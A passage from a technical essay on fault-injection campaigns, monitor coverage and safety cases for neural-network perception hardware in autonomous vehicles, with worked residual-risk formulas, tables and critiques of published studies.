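3. The SDC rule captures the dangerous outputs.
4. The test inputs represent those in use.
5. The network, number format and compiled code are the ones in the product.
6. An alarm leads to a safe state in time.

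Tung and colleagues' simulations showed that single-bit flips don't represent every hardware fault. An engineer who doesn't know how often each kind of fault occurs can still calculate a cautious figure by measuring s × (1 − c) for each kind separately and using the highest value. The value for the true mixture of faults can't be higher than that, provided the engineer has measured every important kind.

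Sample size matters more for the residual rate than for coverage. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 92 of 100 SDCs, with a 95 per cent interval from 84.8 to 96.5 per cent. For ConvNet, that interval corresponds to a residual rate between 5.5 and 24 FIT, so the campaign couldn't show whether the chip meets the limit. The remedy is to calculate the residual rate from the lower end of the coverage interval. The faults also have to come from a known sampling scheme. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a learning algorithm that chooses each next fault and is rewarded for raising the measured coverage. This reward favours faults that are easy to detect, so the resulting percentage shouldn't be used in the formula.

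### Dangerous outputs and realistic inputs

An SDC rule based on the top label treats a change from "bus" to "truck" as being as serious as one from "pedestrian" to "background". The term "critical" does little to separate such cases, since *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* applies it to any fault that changes the prediction.

A broad rule is acceptable if the engineer uses it for both s and c. Suppose faults cause 100 SDCs, of which 20 are dangerous, and the monitor misses five SDCs, all of them dangerous. Using the broad rule for both values gives five undetected SDCs, which is an upper limit on the number of undetected dangerous ones. If the engineer instead multiplies the 20 dangerous SDCs by the overall miss rate of 5 per cent, the result is one undetected dangerous SDC, when the true number is five.

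The upper limit holds only if the rule includes every dangerous output. A rule based on labels may not, because a classifier's top label contains no information about position or delay. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) corrupted the output of a simulated car's perception system and measured the effect on collisions. Missed objects, blind regions, angle errors, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. The result for phantom objects is also evidence against the common assumption that false detections are harmless.

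The best response is to let the error affect how the car drives. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a hardware-in-the-loop setup, in which real computing hardware drives a simulated car. It flips bits in CPU registers and, using NVBitFI, in GPU registers. The errors then pass through the rest of the driving software, so the test can count collisions instead of changed labels. But each run takes as long as a drive, so an engineer can test far fewer faults than with single images, and the confidence interval is wider.

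Closed-loop driving also helps with the objection that test images are too easy. Many campaigns use only images that the network classifies correctly without a fault, and these probably include too few borderline cases. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a case in which the driving software Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently as the car approached, and reliably only about half a second before hitting them. In such frames, a small numerical error could decide whether the network reports a person.

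An engineer can draw test inputs from recorded drives in their natural proportions, then report coverage separately for frames where the network has low confidence. If coverage is much lower for those frames, the average isn't a good basis for a claim about pedestrians at night. No collection of recordings includes every driving condition, so the engineer has to state which conditions the claim covers, such as daylight on motorways.

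### The build that goes into the product

Researchers often measure coverage on an unmodified FP32 PyTorch model, but the product may run an INT8 version that a compiler has rearranged. A range check that does well in FP32 may catch very few faults in that version.

Calling the product "an 8-bit network" can also mislead. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) injected faults into one component of a quantised network at a time and found that the 32-bit components, the biases and accumulators, were more sensitive than the 8-bit ones. The 32-bit format has far more range than the data need, so flipping a high bit causes a very large error. A campaign that corrupts only the stored 8-bit weights therefore leaves out the most sensitive components.

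Compilation changes which values a single fault can affect. According to *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, corrupting one machine operation can alter several intermediate results or parameters. A different compiler version may assign registers differently and so change which values a fault corrupts together. It may also merge two layers, so the activation the monitor was supposed to check never reaches memory.

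Instruction-level tools such as NVBitFI largely resolve this objection because they work on the compiled program, so the manufacturer can run the campaign on the exact files it ships. The main difficulty is keeping the measurement current, since a retrained network has new weights and activation limits. A sensible compromise is to run a full campaign for each major version and a smaller one for each update, and to agree beforehand how large a drop in coverage triggers another full campaign.

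### After the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a useful response. The car can hand control to the driver, but MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, argues that people can't reliably take over when an automated vehicle fails and make poor safety drivers. The car can also stop, but *Perception-Guided Fuzzing* counts unnecessary stops among its adverse outcomes because they may cause rear-end collisions on a motorway.

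Repeating the inference is the best response to a transient fault. At 100 images a second, this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres. If a bit has flipped in a stored weight, the system must reload the weights first, which takes longer. A permanent defect requires a second chip or a simpler fallback system. In each case, the engineer has to measure the time from fault to response, including any delay before the monitor runs.

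If r is the probability that the response prevents harm once the monitor has raised an alarm, the formula becomes

residual rate = λ × s × (1 − c × r)

If the monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous silent data corruptions (c) and the response prevents harm in 95 per cent of the detected cases (r), 5.95 per cent of dangerous corruptions still cause harm, although the monitor misses only 1 per cent. Raising coverage to 99.9 per cent would lower the harmful share only to 5.1 per cent. The manufacturer should therefore work on the response instead of the monitor.

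### A worked safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Geissler and colleagues built a prototype of one in 2021 for image classifiers with range checks. The top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors, and three goals support it:

- The system detects critical soft errors. The evidence is that wrong answers nearly always coincide with activations outside the limits, and that a separate check finds NaNs and infinities.
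- The system mitigates soft errors. The evidence is the fall in the SDC rate when the network replaces out-of-range values.
- The system doesn't make errors more severe. Geissler and colleagues supply evidence for this from one application, vehicle classification.

They also state their assumptions, which include a realistic fault model, a known rate of soft errors, a suitable data set for setting the limits, a number format with eight exponent bits, and a fallback or a repeat run for errors the system can't correct. These are much the same premises as above. Stating them is a strength, because a manufacturer with an INT8 chip can see at once that the argument doesn't apply.

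For the vehicle example, they retrained ResNet-50 on pictures from traffic cameras and tested it on 1,100 images, 100 from each of 11 classes. They sorted the classes into vulnerable road users (pedestrians and bicycles), other road users, and background. A confusion is critical if it moves an object to a less vulnerable group. These are the results for one fault, in the sign or exponent bits only:

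| Fault in | Repair | Images with a wrong label | Images with a critical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | None | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Weight | Clamping to the limit | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Weight | Zeroing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Activation | None | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Activation | Clamping to the limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Activation | Zeroing | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Without repair, activation faults caused fewer wrong labels than weight faults, but a much larger share of those labels were critical. Weight faults tended to turn other classes into "car", the class with the most training images, which is harmless under this rule for most classes. Activation faults most often produced "background", which is always critical. The repairs removed similar proportions of critical and harmless confusions, which is the evidence for the goal about severity.

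A weakness of the grouping is that it puts motorcycles in the less vulnerable group with buses and trucks, so misclassifying a motorcycle as a car counts as harmless. Each class also has the same number of images, whereas a camera on a real road mostly captures cars and background.

### The risk formula

Geissler and colleagues express the aim of the safety case as a formula. For each type of fault i,

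P_loss(i) = P_failure(i) × [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))]

and the total risk is the sum of P_loss(i) × severity(i). They base it on Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, who were concerned with human supervisors in test cars and argue that a safety case must consider how well supervisors handle the failures that actually occur.

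The formula adds the two miss probabilities. If the system avoids harm only when detection and mitigation both succeed, harm follows when at least one of them fails. The probability of that is never more than the sum, so the formula gives an upper bound. With a detection probability d, and a probability m that mitigation succeeds after detection, the exact value is

1 − dm = (1 − d) + (1 − m) − (1 − d)(1 − m)

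For d = 0.99 and m = 0.95, the sum is 0.06 and the exact value is 0.0595, so the difference hardly matters. For d = 0.6 and m = 0.3, the sum is 1.1, which can't be a probability, while the exact value is 0.82. The bound is cautious in both cases because it is higher than the exact value, but it is useful only for good monitors.

For range checks, the sum also counts some misses twice. The same comparison triggers both the alarm and the repair. Geissler and colleagues use the SDC rate after repair as the probability that mitigation fails, but that rate already includes faults that the check missed.

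A more serious problem is that, for weight faults, they associate P_detection with the share of alarms that accompany a wrong or invalid output, which exceeds 99 per cent. The formula needs the share of harmful faults that raise an alarm. For weight faults both shares are close to 99 per cent or higher, so the mix-up doesn't matter. For activation faults in VGG-16, the first is 83 per cent and the second rounds to 100 per cent. Using the first share would make a detector with few false alarms but many misses look much safer than it is.

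### Industrial campaigns

ISO 26262 limits the absolute failure rate and also sets a minimum for the single-point fault metric, roughly the share of the chip's fault rate that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. The minimum is 90 per cent for level B, 97 for level C and 99 for level D, the strictest. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* says that diagnostic coverage is often the deciding factor for compliance, and that brute-force fault-injection campaigns on complex automotive chips are prohibitively expensive.

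*Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, by Likhopoy, Park and colleagues, describes how Samsung and Siemens measured fault coverage for a neural-network accelerator that processes video in a car. The main safety mechanism is a self-test, in which the chip runs known data through the accelerator, computes a checksum of the result and compares it with a stored reference. Engineers ran the chip design on an emulator, a machine that imitates a circuit much faster than software simulation, and held one wire at a time at 0 or 1. They injected only permanent faults of this kind. The self-test couldn't detect a temporary fault between two tests anyway, such as a particle strike that corrupts one image.

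The first tests detected 36.7 per cent of the faults in one processing block. In another, the engineers began with a test from real software, which detected 38.3 per cent. They then rewrote the tests so that small errors would survive to the output. For example, they chose data whose positive and negative products nearly cancelled, because a single wrong bit changes a sum in the middle of its range but may not change one at its maximum. Detection rose to 90.3 per cent in the first block after five rounds of rewriting, and to 82.0 per cent in the second after eight.

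The final diagnostic coverage was 91.49 per cent, just above the target of 91.21, which was the 90 per cent for level B plus a margin for sampling error. The calculation counts faults that the engineers or their tools judged harmless as covered. That suits the single-point fault metric, but it isn't detection coverage. The published counts allow two other calculations, with the same weights for the blocks:

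| Treatment of faults | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Harmless faults count as covered, other faults without visible effect as missed (published method) | 91.5% |
| Leave out the harmless faults, count other faults without visible effect as missed | 89.3% |
| Leave out all undetected faults without visible effect | 97.2% |

The uncertainty comes from faults that changed nothing in any test. Some are harmless, but others would matter with data the tests didn't include. They dominate the control block, where the published coverage is 63.4 per cent. Of 4,582 faults there, the tests detected 241, and the engineers or tools classed 2,663 as harmless. Another 93 had a visible effect but raised no alarm, and most of the rest had no visible effect. This block accounts for only 2 per cent of the chip's estimated fault rate, so it hardly affects the total.

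An engineer who puts the published 91.5 per cent into the residual formula must leave out s, because the percentage already accounts for harmless faults and multiplying by s would count them twice.

Nabil, Saied and colleagues, in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, connected an emulated accelerator, NVIDIA's NVDLA, to a virtual processor running the normal driver software, which was ten times as fast as emulating the whole chip. They injected faults while the accelerator ran an image classifier and compared the results with stored references. They report an accuracy loss of about 10 per cent with one fault and 95 per cent with 32 faults at once. They also call the 10 per cent a detection rate, so both figures may instead be the share of results that differed from the reference. Either way, the figures measure how often faults do harm. The comparison catches every changed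 result because the correct answers are stored in advance, and a car has no such answers while driving.

Their other test measured detection on a simple controller for a serial connection. A timeout caught 44 per cent of 82 faults, and comparing the returned data with the data sent caught 65 per cent. Together they caught 96.3 per cent, more than the 80 per cent expected if they worked independently. The timeout detects transfers that never finish, while the comparison detects those that finish with wrong data. Combining different kinds of monitor may be an easier way to reach high coverage than perfecting a single monitor.

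### Errors outside the campaign

A fault-injection campaign compares a faulty run with a golden run, so it can't reveal an error that occurs in both. Suppose a design error makes every chip of one model round certain products incorrectly. The golden run contains the same wrong products, so the comparison shows no difference. Finding such errors requires a mathematical proof or a reference from a different design.

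Faults in the monitor are a partial exception. A gate-level campaign can inject them, unlike a tool that corrupts only weights and activations. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a satellite accelerator with redundant circuits, error-correcting codes, and voters that compare three copies of a signal and pass on the majority value. In 100,000 gate-level injections per scenario, the remaining failures that reached memory came from faults in the voters and the error-correction logic. An engineer who had excluded those circuits from the injections would have reported almost perfect protection.

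Coverage of random faults also doesn't carry over to faults caused by attackers. *AFarePart* (2025) points out that attackers may target the parts of a network where faults have the most impact.

The largest omission is the network's own mistakes. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) compared such mistakes with those caused by hardware faults in 30 image classifiers. They sorted the classes by how a self-driving car should react, so confusing a person with a vehicle, or either with a household object, counted as safety-critical, but confusing a boy with a girl did not. They flipped one random bit in the output of one layer, 3,000 times for each network.

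Mistakes caused by hardware faults should not be treated as ordinary misclassifications, because they are more often safety-critical. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, faults changed 1 to 4 per cent of the answers. Of these changes, 26 per cent were safety-critical, 4.1 times the share among the mistakes that the networks made on healthy hardware. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, 37 per cent were safety-critical, 2.3 times the share on healthy hardware. A network on healthy hardware usually confuses similar things, such as an apple and a pear, whereas a fault can make it label a man as a mushroom.

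These are shares of failures, however, and the comparison reverses for absolute rates. The ImageNet classifiers were wrong on about 25 per cent of images without any fault. If about 6 per cent of those mistakes were safety-critical, that is 1.6 per cent of all images. In about 0.5 per cent of runs with a fault, the fault caused a safety-critical change. Even during a fault, then, the network was about three times as likely to make a dangerous mistake by itself as because of the fault. Faults are also rare, occurring once every 360 billion images at 1,000 FIT and 100 images a second.

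### A good monitor on a bad network

Suppose a monitor has 99 per cent coverage of hardware faults, and the network it monitors misses 5 per cent of pedestrians on healthy hardware. If the network processes 100 images a second, each showing one pedestrian, it misses 18,000 pedestrians an hour without any hardware fault. If hardware faults cause dangerous SDCs at 10 FIT, they add one miss every 100 million hours, and the monitor reduces this to one every 10 billion hours.

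The monitor will flag hardly any of the 18,000 images, because the arithmetic was correct. A second copy of the network misses the same pedestrians, the checksums match, and the activations are probably within their limits. If the campaign used only images that the network handles correctly, it can't measure coverage on these images.

Counting images somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a network that misses a person in one frame can detect them a few frames later. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But misses cluster. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing* found eight collisions in 1,200 simulated drives without any hardware fault, and in one of them Apollo never detected a deer in the road. If the 5 per cent are people the network misses in every frame, the car is unsafe no matter how well its monitor works.

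The manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence for the two problems. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network that fails to detect a person while running on a fault-free chip hasn't malfunctioned in that sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough.

The monitor is most useful against permanent defects. If a stuck wire made the network miss another 20 per cent of pedestrians, that car would miss five times as many on every drive until someone replaced the chip. The monitor's chance of detecting such a defect depends on its coverage of stuck wires, which a campaign of single bit flips doesn't measure.
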